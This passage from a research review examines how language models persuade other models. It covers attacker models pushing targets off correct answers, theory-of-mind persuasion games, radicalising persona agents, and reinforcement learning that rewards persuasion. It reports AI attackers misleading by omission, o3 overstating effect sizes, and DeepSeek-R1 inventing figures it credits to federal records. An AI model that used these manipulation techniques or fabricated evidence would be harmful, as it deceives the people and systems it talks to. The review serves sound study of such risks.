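In one case, the target responded to the content of the message and not only its length. When the researchers substituted Gemini's thinking on the same question, the persuasion rate fell to 32.4%, well below the rate for the argument alone. They take this to mean that flawed or contradictory reasoning makes a target harder to persuade. Sound reasoning could equally explain the drop. If Gemini worked out that the answer was A, the target would have read a case for A immediately before an argument for D. The researchers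 matched the length of the padding, random tokens and repeated conclusion to Hunyuan's thinking, but not to Gemini's.

It is also unclear whether padding persuades the target. Hundreds of meaningless tokens might instead disrupt a small model, which would then be likely to pick D because it was the only answer anyone had proposed. One check would be to test whether a long run of padding also makes the target abandon a correct answer when no one has argued against it. In a separate test with ordinary text, the researchers varied the length limit on the attacker's argument, and longer arguments were usually, but not always, more persuasive. This makes it less likely that disruption is the whole explanation, but a longer argument can also contain more reasons.

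All the substitution results come from one attacker and one target, each with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), which is small even by 2025 standards. Larger models may be much better at ignoring filler, so these results don't show that a 2026 frontier model would give up a correct answer because of a page of random tokens.

### What the target paid attention to

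Zhao and colleagues also examined Qwen2.5-7B's attention weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes to the next one, as the model chose its answer. In one example, each token of the attacker's conclusion received an average of 0.63% of the attention in the final layer, while each token of the explanation received 0.03%. When the researchers masked the key tokens of the conclusion and left the explanation in place, the target no longer accepted the attacker's answer.

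This fits the finding that one restated conclusion is so effective, but it is weaker evidence than the substitution test. A target that has to produce a letter would naturally attend to the place where the attacker names one. Masking that part may also obscure which option the attacker favours, leaving the target nothing to agree with. The researchers acknowledge that attention doesn't establish cause and that masking can remove the answer itself.

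### Longer reasoning persuades even when it is wrong

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested reasoning text in a more ordinary setting, where a user disagrees with a model's answer. They used eight non-reasoning models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, and questions from five multiple-choice tests. After a model answered, they sent it a rebuttal taken from another model that had reached a different answer. The other model had tried to answer correctly and had not been told to mislead.

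Targets gave up correct answers more often when they saw more of a faulty argument. Those whose first answer was correct switched 45.2% of the time when shown the full reasoning behind the wrong answer, 34.3% when half the sentences were removed, and 16.4% when shown only the answer. Seven of the eight models followed this order. The exception, GPT-4.1, switched about as often when it saw only the answer (10.1%) as when it saw half the reasoning (9.6%).

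The full version was also the longest, so its length, rather than its reasoning, may have made it more persuasive. To address this problem, Kim and Khashabi had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the reasoning in the original answer and the rebuttal on a 25-point scale in 319 cases. The rebuttal's reasoning scored an average of 0.89 points higher than the original answer's when the target switched, and 2.58 points lower when the target kept its original answer.

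Better-reasoned rebuttals thus seem somewhat more persuasive. But the study deliberately included many cases in which the target was wrong and the rebuttal was right, and correct answers usually come with better reasoning. Some of this relationship must therefore reflect targets accepting good corrections, as they should. Testing whether better reasoning helps an attacker would require comparing only wrong rebuttals of equal length.

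The wording of the rebuttal had a larger effect than the reasoning in it. A short, confident correction from the user, with no reasons, made targets switch from a correct answer 75.7% of the time, far more than the full reasoning did. Across all cases, right and wrong, the confident correction succeeded 84.5% of the time and the full reasoning 56.1%. The "answer only" version also gave no reasons, but it was neutral in tone and included a request to weigh the new answer against the target's earlier analysis. It succeeded in 24.1% of cases.

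Part of this is deference to users. When the researchers showed a target its own answer and the other model's reasoning side by side and asked which was better, it chose the other answer 43.6% of the time, compared with 56.1% when the same reasoning came as a user's rebuttal. GPT-4o mini was the only model that didn't follow this pattern. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the attacker's message came from another participant, so the two studies' rates aren't comparable. In both, though, simply stating the conclusion was surprisingly persuasive compared with explaining it.

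### Thinking makes a target harder to persuade

Turning on the target's thinking had a more consistent effect than turning on the attacker's. On factual questions, it lowered the persuasion rate by an average of 3.4 points when the attacker's thinking was hidden and by 10.4 points when it was visible. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on were the most resistant targets when Llama-3-8B was the attacker.

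This is probably partly because the target had to answer with a single letter, so with thinking off it couldn't reason between reading the attacker's message and replying. Zhao and colleagues also asked ordinary models to think step by step, which helped the models resist a little, but less than a trained thinking mode helped the reasoning models.

Thinking gave less protection on opinions. In the follow-up with the 1-to-5 scale, Qwen2.5-7B moved Hunyuan by 0.53 of the available distance when Hunyuan's thinking was on and 0.87 when it was off. The researchers cite this large difference as their example, but with the other three attackers the difference was between 0 and 0.04. A thinking target can also reason its way into the attacker's conclusion. In one example in the paper, about which animals pandemic flu viruses arise in, the target went through the attacker's points, accepted a changed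 definition of the question and arrived at the wrong answer.

The researchers also told targets to look for misleading or unsupported statements before answering, which lowered the persuasion rate for several models. But the instruction also let targets write out an evaluation first, so the benefit may come from the extra reasoning as much as from the warning. The researchers note that the instruction can also make a target reject useful corrections.

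Reasoning models seem to keep some of this advantage in longer conversations. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, pressured nine of them over several turns, and most held to their answers significantly better than ordinary models did. Misleading suggestions still worked on all nine. The study compares different models, so the advantage could come from training as well as from thinking at run time. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, found that classic persuasion techniques still made three newer reasoning models more likely to comply with requests they should refuse.

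These results are slightly reassuring for systems in which models argue over facts. If every model thinks before it writes and keeps its thinking private, the targets become somewhat harder to persuade and the attackers, on average, become no more persuasive.

### A single message leaves no room for a plan

The main limit of Zhao and colleagues' experiment is that the attacker wrote one message and never saw a reply, so it could not find out what the target doubted, drop an argument that had failed, or save a point for later. Private thinking seems most likely to improve these abilities, so the experiment tested thinking in a setting where it could help least.

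Some evidence suggests that the length of the debate matters. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of persuasion tailored to a particular listener, ran five models through six-turn debates and scored each conversation after every turn. The stronger models gained more from the extra turns, while the smaller ones sometimes repeated similar arguments. A test that stopped after the first message would have missed part of this difference. However, the stronger models differed from the weaker ones in much more than reasoning, so the result doesn't show that thinking was responsible.

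Private thinking may not help even when the attacker has several turns. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave models information about what the other side wanted in a negotiation. The models described those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but this did not reliably get them better deals. They often made offers that suited the other side without asking for something valuable in return.

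As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct multi-turn version of Zhao and colleagues' test, though it would be easy to run. The same attacker would hold two sets of conversations with the same target, one with the attacker's thinking on and one with it off, and the target would never see the thinking. The researchers would need to cap message length, because otherwise the attacker could seem more persuasive with thinking on just because it wrote more. Ideally, they would also give the attacker a goal other than defending a false exam answer.

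## Can reasoning models plan around what a particular target knows and wants?

Reasoning models can plan well around what a target knows and wants if someone gives them that information, but in the best controlled tests they mostly failed to find it out for themselves. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 far outscored people when they could see the target's knowledge and preferences, but did no better than chance when they had to ask. When o3 talked to people instead of a scripted target, it still persuaded about half of them, apparently without working out what each person knew.

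Psychologists usually test theory of mind by asking a spectator to predict what someone will do. In the best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, someone moves it while she is away, and a child has to say where she will look for it. A persuader must also find out what the target knows and values, work out how each piece of information would change the target's choice, and disclose only the pieces that help. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, built a game called MindGames to test this kind of planning with theory of mind. They call the attacker the persuader because both people and models played that role.

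### Why telling the target everything fails

In MindGames, two players discuss three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine and wants a particular proposal to win. The target knows only five and has its own likes and dislikes.

In an invented game of the same form, a school is choosing between three lunch menus, and the persuader wants menu A. The target likes more choice for students and better animal welfare, and dislikes higher costs. It gives a menu one point for each effect it likes, subtracts one for each effect it dislikes, and counts any effect it doesn't know about as zero.

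| Menu | What the target knows | What it doesn't know | Score at the start | Score after two disclosures | Score after all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No effect on choice or cost | Better animal welfare | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | No effect on cost | More choice, better animal welfare | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | More choice, no effect on animal welfare | Higher cost | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target starts out preferring menu C. If the persuader only praises menu A, the two menus tie at one point each, and the target in MindGames breaks ties by keeping its earlier choice. To get the target to switch to A, the persuader also has to mention that C costs more.

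If the persuader discloses all four missing facts, B wins with two points, and no true statement can then lower its score. Which facts the persuader should disclose also depends on what the target values. If the target cared only about choice, the two facts that won the game for A would have no effect.

The game blocks false statements about the proposals, so a persuader can mislead only by leaving things out. This is still a mild form of manipulation, because a successful persuader gets the target to accept A when a fully informed target would have picked B.

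### Reasoning helped when the target's preferences were visible

The target in the 2025 study was a scripted program. It used GPT-4o to sort each incoming message into disclosures and questions, but it chose between the proposals by fixed arithmetic, so flattery and rhetoric had no effect on it. It replied with standard sentences, and it gave truthful details of its information and preferences only when a persuader asked for them.

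In the "revealed" condition, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, so it could win with a single well-chosen message. In the "hidden" condition, it had to ask for this information and had eight turns to do so.

A persuader could also win by luck. Moore and colleagues calculated the odds for one that blurts out *n* facts at random, possibly repeating itself. Two of the nine facts are needed to win, two spoil the game and five make no difference. The persuader has to avoid both spoilers and hit both winners:

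P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

A random persuader that makes more disclosures is more likely to reveal both winning facts, but also more likely to reveal a spoiler. Its highest possible success rate is 7.5%, with six disclosures. The researchers used a higher figure, 10%, as their threshold for chance.

In the revealed condition, o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, won 78% of its games, and DeepSeek-R1 won about 70%. The non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, won 20% or less. The 124 human participants won 22%.

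In the hidden condition, people won 29% of their games. o1-preview did not score significantly above the 10% threshold, and the other models did about as well. (The paper gives inconsistent figures for o1-preview's score, which imply it was between 10% and 20%.) The reasoning models beat the ordinary ones by 50 percentage points or more when the target's state was visible, but had no clear advantage when it was hidden.

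The researchers let every model write out a plan before each message, so having somewhere to plan doesn't fully explain the gap in the revealed condition. Lacking such a place was one possible explanation for DeepSeek-V3's weak results as a jailbreaker. But no two models in the study differ only in their reasoning training, so other differences may explain some of the gap.

The human scores are a weak baseline. Some participants won every game and others won none, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many didn't fully take in the instructions. Players must also track up to 17 pieces of information, which is much easier for a model that can write pages of notes.

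### o1-preview disclosed too much and asked too little

The transcripts show why o1-preview did badly in the hidden condition. In its first message, it disclosed an average of 2.3 facts, while people disclosed 0.5 and asked more questions. People asked about everything they needed to know in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%. In about an eighth of its hidden games, o1-preview disclosed so much that the target permanently settled on the wrong proposal, which almost never happened in the revealed condition.

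People also made better use of the eight turns. None of them had won after one message, but 20% had after three and 29% after eight. The models did about as well with one message as with eight.

The researchers tried four variations on the hidden condition, with 20 games each. When they replaced free conversation with an explicit choice between asking and disclosing, o1-preview won 80% of its games, about as many as when it could see the target's state. When they showed it an example of a successful game, it won 60%. Hinting that it might want to ask about preferences got it to ask more, but didn't clearly help it win.

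Some variations got the ordinary models to ask all the necessary questions, in up to 100% of games, but they still didn't win more often because they couldn't work out what to do with the answers. o1-preview mostly could, but it was weak at deciding to ask. DeepSeek-R1 fell between the two, since it improved only when it had the explicit choice.

Moore and colleagues conclude that models lack the causal understanding of other minds that leads people to ask questions. But o1-preview won 80% of its games when given an explicit choice of moves, which counts against this conclusion because a model with no usable picture of the target should not do that well. A simpler reading is that o1-preview could use the answers but didn't tend to look for them. With only 20 games per variation, the evidence is too thin to settle on either reading.

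### o3 persuaded people without passing the planning test

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with o3, a stronger reasoning model from 2025, and then replaced the scripted target with people. The table shows both papers' results by type of target.

| Target | Persuader | Won, state hidden | Won, state revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
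| Scripted program | o1-preview | Not above chance | 78% |
| Scripted program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Scripted program | People | 29% | 22% |
| People playing assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People playing assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 did no better than o1-preview. It did ask questions in the hidden condition, 4.7 per game compared with 6.1 for people, but it disclosed 5.3 facts per game compared with their 2.5. In one published conversation, it made claims about all three proposals in its first message and didn't ask about the target's values until its fourth. The answer showed that the target disliked both benefits o3 had been promoting. o3 then claimed that another effect was several times larger than those two, although the game specifies only the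 direction of each effect, not its size. The program ignored this claim, but a person might not have.

In the second experiment, the targets were people who were given a set of values to follow and a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the hidden condition, o3 asked them only 0.4 questions per game and still won 51% of the time. Its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only in the revealed condition.

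To find out how o3 was winning, the researchers calculated what the scripted program would have chosen after the same disclosures. In the hidden condition, o3's disclosures would have persuaded the program in only 2% of games. So o3 rarely found the right combination of facts, and something else must have persuaded the people.

Ties explain part of the difference. In the lunch game, praising A brings it level with C, and the program sticks with C. A person who sees no difference between two menus may go along with the other player. People made the same choice as the program in 61% of games, an equally good one in another 20%, and a better one in the remaining 19%. They almost never made a worse one, so most of this persuasion didn't trick them into a bad choice. People also volunteer what they care about, so the persuader doesn't have to ask.

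In the third experiment, the targets used their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. A persuader could now win by changing what the target cared about. In one case, o3 argued that tight safety controls on AI often hide problems, which recasts a value instead of supplying a missing fact. o3 won 94% of the games counted in the revealed condition, but that was only 17 of 18. The researchers had excluded about three-quarters of o3's completed games because the target's first choice didn't match the survey. When they included those games, o3's lead over people in the revealed condition remained, but the difference between o3's two conditions did not.

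The title's claim, that models persuade without planning theory of mind, fits these results reasonably well. The comparison with the program shows that o3 seldom disclosed the right facts, but not that it ignored what people told it. o3 might have adjusted its tone or emphasis to each person, which the program's arithmetic doesn't take into account. Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that o3 might have failed against the program because the program was an unfamiliar and unusually unhelpful conversation partner, or because o3 has general trouble planning over several steps.

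Neither paper used a language model as the target, so neither shows how o3 would do against one. A model would probably behave more like the people than like the program, because chatbots tend to volunteer information and Kim and Khashabi's experiments showed that a confident assertion without reasons can sway them. If so, an attacker could often persuade another model without planning around what it knows.

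### Reading the other side is easier than using what one reads

No one seems to have published results for MindGames' hidden condition with a model newer than o3. The closest test of newer models involves no conversation. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to give simulated characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, to make Olivia wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, a model could let her see it there, send her out and then move it. This reverses the Sally test, because the model has to create the false belief instead of predicting its effects.

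On the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, GPT-5 (2025) succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 was the only model to beat the human participants. The researchers also asked the models ordinary questions about who believed what in matching stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly for 84% of the tasks, more than GPT-5's 77%, so it could usually follow the characters' beliefs but usually failed to bring them about. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model, so reasoning training evidently doesn't guarantee this kind of planning.

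GPT-5's result shows progress at planning around what others believe, but the task resembles MindGames' revealed condition. The characters do whatever the model directs and have no hidden preferences, and the model has nobody to question.

The negotiators that Cosentino and colleagues tested could question each other, but they rarely used the information they had about each other to get better deals. Two copies of Qwen3-235B bargained over ten terms of a car sale, such as price, colour and warranty. Even when neither copy was given information about the other's priorities, each inferred some of them from the conversation more accurately than chance.

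When only the seller had a ranked summary of the buyer's priorities, the buyer's average result rose by 0.069 on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is ideal. The seller's fell by 0.044. The buyer's gain is large compared with the margin of error, but the seller's loss could be chance. When the two disagreed about a feature such as the model or the interior, the buyer got its way in 63% to 91% of cases, and sellers who gave in didn't get a higher price in return.

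The researchers then made both sides write down, before every offer, what they would give up and what they would ask for. Each plan looked sensible on its own, but the deals were no more efficient, and among informed pairs the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) describes a similar gap in a small negotiating model, which learned to report its opponent's priorities better than it learned to act on them.

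DeepSeek-R1 took part in both kinds of test. It won about 70% of revealed MindGames but, like Qwen3, gained no reliable advantage from inside information in negotiation. The likely reason for the difference is that a model can work out the solution to a revealed MindGames problem before sending its first message, much as it would solve a mathematics problem. In a negotiation, the best offer depends on how the other side answers the last one, so the model can't work everything out in advance. The role may also matter, since a model trained to be helpful could easily start serving the customer's interests when it plays a seller.

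The evidence suggests that reasoning helps an attacker calculate which facts will sway a target whose knowledge and values are already known. Nobody has shown that it makes an attacker better at discovering that knowledge and those values, or at adjusting a plan as the target responds. These tests cover models up to GPT-5, and late-2026 models may do better.

### Reinforcing a belief worked better than promoting an unimportant one

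Finding out what a target cares about can help an attacker a lot, and a small model can do it when instructed to. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B, a non-reasoning model from 2024, played both attacker and target. Each of 3,309 targets took on a persona based on a real respondent to an American social survey. The attacker first talked to the target until it identified a belief that mattered to the target, such as that satisfying work is important to well-being. The target also picked the statement that mattered least to it from a list of ten trivial ones, such as that tea is more relaxing than coffee.

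Over 30 turns, the attacker then tried to make the target more extreme about one of the two beliefs. Every five turns, the researchers asked the target how important the belief was, how it felt about supporters and opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would join a violent protest or go to war for it. In control conversations, the attacker discussed the same beliefs neutrally. The researchers compared the two approaches by subtracting each one's control:

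Δ = (reinforcing − its control) − (promoting − its control)

A positive Δ means that reinforcing an important belief had the larger effect. Δ was positive on all six measures, and the result held in a repeat of the experiment with Qwen3-8B. Promoting the trivial belief also made targets more extreme than its control did, but the difference was smaller. Beliefs related to the important one shifted along with it, while the trivial one stayed fairly stable, which makes it less likely that the targets were just giving ever larger numbers.

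However, the comparison doesn't isolate how important a belief was to the target, because the beliefs also differed in subject. It is easier to play someone who would give money for better jobs than someone who would give it for tea. Δ was also positive from the start of the conversation, which is odd, because subtracting the controls should remove any initial difference. The attacker's instructions also gave it an extreme position of its own, including large commitments of time and money, and targets may have partly copied this position.

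The targets were models role-playing people, so these results show how far a model's answers can shift while it plays a persona. They are not direct evidence about radicalising people, as Seckin and colleagues stress.

### The attackers rarely chose their own tactics

Seckin and colleagues also compared seven tactics for reinforcing an important belief, including flattery, emotional support and unverified claims. All of them worked better than neutral conversation, but none was best on every measure. Criticising the belief's opponents produced the greatest commitment of time and the most acceptance of violence. Some models confused the belief's supporters with its opponents, which made this tactic appear to produce less hostility towards opponents than the others did. The difference disappeared when those cases were excluded.

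The researchers assigned the attacker one of these tactics and told it to use no other. In an eighth setting the attacker could choose, but the researchers compared how extreme the targets became, not which tactics the attacker picked or whether it matched them to the persona. The experiment therefore shows that tactics differ in their effects, so choosing well might matter, but it doesn't show that a model can choose well. The jailbreak study by Hagendorff and colleagues has the same problem, because its attackers mostly used the tactics in their instructions.

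*Think Thrice Before You Speak* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the choice itself. Models read written persuasion dialogues, judged whether the listener was unwilling, hesitant or willing, and predicted which of nine strategies the persuader would use next. GPT-5 judged the listener's attitude correctly 71.6% of the time but predicted the strategy correctly only 22.8% of the time. When asked to reason step by step, it scored 70.9% and 21.2%. Gemini 3 Pro's scores also fell slightly. Both models were already trained to reason, so asking them to think step by step may have made little difference.

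The correct answer was whatever strategy the persuader in the dialogue used next, whether or not it was the best move, so the low strategy scores don't prove that GPT-5 is bad at choosing strategies. One strategy, stating a view, makes up about 30% of the labels in the whole collection, so always guessing that strategy would probably score higher than GPT-5 did. GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model, also scored higher, at 27.1%.

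There is almost no evidence on whether reasoning helps a model choose a strategy, because researchers have mostly assigned the tactics or measured how well a model predicts someone else's. A better experiment would let an attacker model choose a tactic for each target, with reasoning on and off, and compare its success with that of randomly assigned tactics.

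## Can training teach a model to persuade over several turns?

Training that rewards persuasion directly can make a model much more persuasive over several turns. In one study, a model with only 3 billion parameters trained this way shifted other models' opinions more, on average, than DeepSeek-R1 did. The evidence is mixed on whether training on mathematics and code has a similar effect. R1 was the most persuasive of seven models in one study but only as persuasive as a much smaller non-reasoning model in another. In a third, it was worse than DeepSeek-V3 at reaching its goals.

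### Selective information can persuade even a rational target

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its test on Bayesian persuasion, a theory that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. In this theory, a receiver (the target) must choose an action without knowing the true state of the world, and starts with a belief about how likely each state is. A sender (the attacker) can only decide what information the receiver will get, by fixing in advance a rule for which message it sends in each state. The receiver knows this rule, and the sender can't lie to the receiver or pay it.

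In an invented example, a librarian wants the town council to pay for a new roof. The council thinks there is a 30% chance that the old roof is unsafe, and it will pay only if that chance reaches 50%. The librarian chooses an inspection that always flags an unsafe roof but also flags 40% of sound ones, and tells the council so. If the inspector flags the roof, Bayes' rule gives the council's new belief:

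P(unsafe | flagged) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.30 / 0.58 ≈ 0.52

The council therefore pays. This inspection flags the roof 58% of the time, compared with 30% for a perfectly accurate one. Without an inspection, the council would never pay.

The council makes no mistake here. Its belief rises to 52% after a flag and falls to zero otherwise, which still averages 30%. The librarian gains because the council's belief exceeds the threshold for paying, if only slightly, more often than it would with full information.

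The training reward is the sender's payoff after the message minus the payoff it could expect without one. If a new roof is worth 1 to the librarian, the librarian's payoff is 1 after a flag and 0 after a clean report, for an average of 0.58.

### R1 beat strong attackers as well as small ones

In the experiments, the attacker argued for a debatable claim and was scored on the target's support for it, on a scale from 1 to 7. The target was always Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Cheng and You used 475 claims from four collections of human arguments. The attacker sent either one message or three, and the target replied to each with its view and a question. The table shows the average rise in support.

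| Attacker | One message | Three messages |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |

R1 came first on all four collections in both settings. With three messages, it moved the target about twice as far as GPT-4o, a strong non-reasoning model. Its lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet was smaller, but that model has an optional thinking mode, so it isn't a clean non-reasoning comparison. Every attacker had instructions to think step by step before writing its argument, so GPT-4o could plan too. R1's advantage must therefore come from something else, such as its training or general capability.

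All seven attackers gained more than three times as much from three messages as from one. Cheng and You suggest that persuasive power grows disproportionately when models can adapt their strategies, but they did not test attackers that sent three messages without seeing the replies, so the extra gain could come from repetition or the larger amount of text. R1's lead over GPT-4o widened from 0.17 points with one message to 0.65 with three, but R1 went from gaining about four times as much as GPT-4o to about twice as much.

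The experiments also leave out important parts of the theory. The attacker announced no rule in advance, and it could make up evidence. In one published conversation, the target asked for data and R1 gave exact figures, which it attributed to federal sentencing records, a university study and a public health agency. The target could not check these figures but accepted them.

The average rise in support suggests that the target, Llama, was not very rational. If the scale measures how likely the target thinks a claim is to be true, a well-calibrated target should end up where it started on average, as the council did. Llama either began too sceptical or took one-sided arguments too much at face value. In a check, 45 people judged that Llama's views moved in a reasonable direction in 77% of cases after the first message and 85% after the third, though the participants had seen the same one-sided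 arguments.

### Training on mathematics and code does not clearly carry over

R1's success is weak evidence for transfer because its training went beyond mathematics and code. Comparing R1 with V3 could also understate what reasoning training does, because V3 had learned some of R1's reasoning. *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models, reports that V3's later training included reasoning examples generated by internal versions of R1.

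R1 did less well in other tests. *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) measured how far an attacker shifted a target's agreement with a claim, on a scale from 0 to 100, when each side spoke three times. R1 averaged a shift of 17.0 points across three targets, more than GPT-4o (12.5) but about the same as Gemma 3 27B (17.3), a non-reasoning model from Google with about 4% as many parameters as R1.

*Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared R1 and V3 on SOTOPIA, a set of role-played conversations in which each character has a private goal. GPT-4o rated each character from 0 to 10 on how well it achieved its goal. When GPT-4o also played the other character, R1 scored 6.20 on the hard conversations and V3 scored 6.69. OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as V3, and none of the reasoning models matched GPT-4o's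 6.97. After reading the transcripts, Wang and colleagues reported that the reasoning models often reasoned in circles and lost sight of their social goals.

This is the opposite of the jailbreak result, where R1's average harm score was twice V3's. But characters in SOTOPIA can often reach their goals by cooperating, so it isn't a test of manipulation. GPT-4o judged conversations it had taken part in, and may have scored its own style higher.

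Training a model on one negotiation game does not reliably improve it even at other negotiation games. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained each copy of Qwen3-4B on one of six games and tested it on all six. Training on one price-haggling game raised the score on that game from 0.174 to 0.838 and on a second haggling game from 0.318 to 0.502. But it lowered the score on job negotiations from 0.479 to 0.371, and its average effect on the five other games was about zero. Training on meeting scheduling cut the score on the second haggling game almost in half.

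Training a model to haggle can make it worse at negotiating a job offer, so we can't assume that training it on algebra will make it better. But reasoning training covers far more problems than any one of these games, so it may build more general habits. *MARO* (2026) reports that training in simulated social interaction improved scores in mathematics, which hints at some shared skill but doesn't show that training in mathematics improves social skills.

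### Rewarding persuasion directly works better

Cheng and You also trained Llama-3.2-3B with reinforcement learning, using the rise in the target's support as the reward. Its average effect on Llama-3.1-8B over three messages rose from 0.21 to 0.38. Despite this large relative gain, it was only roughly level with an 8-billion-parameter model that had not been trained this way, and far below R1's 1.27.

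The trained model came closer to R1 against other targets. With a single message, it moved Qwen2.5-7B by 0.71 points, the same as R1, and Mistral-7B by 1.45, compared with R1's 1.48. It had trained only against Llama, so these results show that it hadn't just learned that model's quirks. However, the untrained version moved Qwen and Mistral by 0.61 and 1.21 points, so most of the effect came from how easy they were to persuade.

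Each training episode consisted of one message and one reply, so training didn't reward an attacker for asking a question whose answer would help it later. Rewarding only the end of a long conversation doesn't show which message changed the outcome.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, get round this by measuring the target's attitude after every turn. They make a temporary copy of the conversation and ask the target three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it has become more open to the proposal. For each question, they subtract the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes", and then average the three results to get a belief *B* between −1 and 1. The reward for turn *t* is half the change:

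rₜ = (Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2

A message that moves the target from −0.4 to 0.2 earns the attacker 0.3. The attacker never sees the questions. It also gets a reward at the end, based on the target's decision and a judge's rating of the attacker's strategy.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B this way against Qwen3-14B, which played people with hidden reasons for resisting, such as a dislike of being pressured. In 120 new scenarios, on subjects such as healthcare and personal finance, the trained model won full acceptance in 52.5% of conversations of up to ten turns. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small 2025 model and the best of five attackers without this training, did so in 25.8%. None of the five was a leading model of late 2026, so the result doesn't show how the trained model would compare with one.

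Both kinds of reward were necessary. Acceptance was 35.8% with only the end-of-conversation reward and 19.2% with only the per-turn reward. An attacker trained with only the per-turn reward could make the target more receptive without ever getting it to commit. With both rewards, doubling the weight on the per-turn reward lowered acceptance to 30%.

About 80% of the trained model's opening messages included an open question about the target's concerns, which o1-preview mostly failed to ask in MindGames. The untrained model also asked more questions early on than later, but the trained model followed its questions with many more concrete plans. Most of the gain came from targets that would otherwise have stayed undecided. The skill carried over to targets the model had not met in training, where GPT-5.6 Luna accepted 75% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 45% of the time.

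Reinforcement learning can't reward a move the model never makes. Hua and colleagues found that their untrained model rarely opened with a low offer, so they first had to train it on examples for the two haggling games. After training, the six specialist models averaged 0.619 on their own games, up from 0.389 and equal to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 scored higher, at 0.708.

### Knowing which objections the target holds

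Training usually changes several things at once, so a higher score doesn't show whether the attacker has learned to understand its target. Han and colleagues tried to separate gains in score from gains in understanding. Their plain version of reinforcement learning rewards each message by the fraction of the remaining distance to full agreement that it covers. Moving a target from 40 to 55 points of agreement covers 15 of the remaining 60 points, so it earns 0.25.

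In their full method, ToMAP, the attacker also lists objections that the target might have. A separate small classifier then reads the conversation and estimates how strongly the target holds each objection, and the attacker sees these estimates before it writes. The table gives the average shift in agreement, in points. The trained attackers had practised only against Qwen2.5-7B.

| Attacker | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4 |
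|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, plain reinforcement learning | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, plain reinforcement learning | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ToMAP | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 31.4 |

Against the target used in training, the Qwen attacker gained about 6 points from plain reinforcement learning and another 4.5 from ToMAP. The extra gain depended on having the information during the conversation. Without it, the ToMAP attacker's score fell to 14.5, about the same as with plain reinforcement learning. Giving the information to the untrained attacker didn't help, so the model had to learn how to use it. R1 didn't benefit either.

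An attacker trained with the list of objections but without the estimates reached only 11.9, below plain reinforcement learning. The benefit came from knowing which objections this particular target held. The estimates didn't have to be very accurate. The classifier was exactly right only 60% of the time, but replacing its estimates with the target's real answers raised the score by just 0.2.

So the attacker learned to use estimates about the target, but a separate classifier made those estimates. The classifier was trained on about 25,000 examples of Qwen2.5-7B's own answers, which an attacker facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't have. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to make the same estimates, it was exactly right 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

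Longer messages don't explain the gains. The training penalised arguments over 200 tokens, and their length stayed similar across the trained versions. When each side spoke ten times, the plain version's lead over the untrained model shrank to about 1 point, while ToMAP's final lead was almost 12 points. The plain version had become more repetitive during training, which is probably one reason it stopped making progress.

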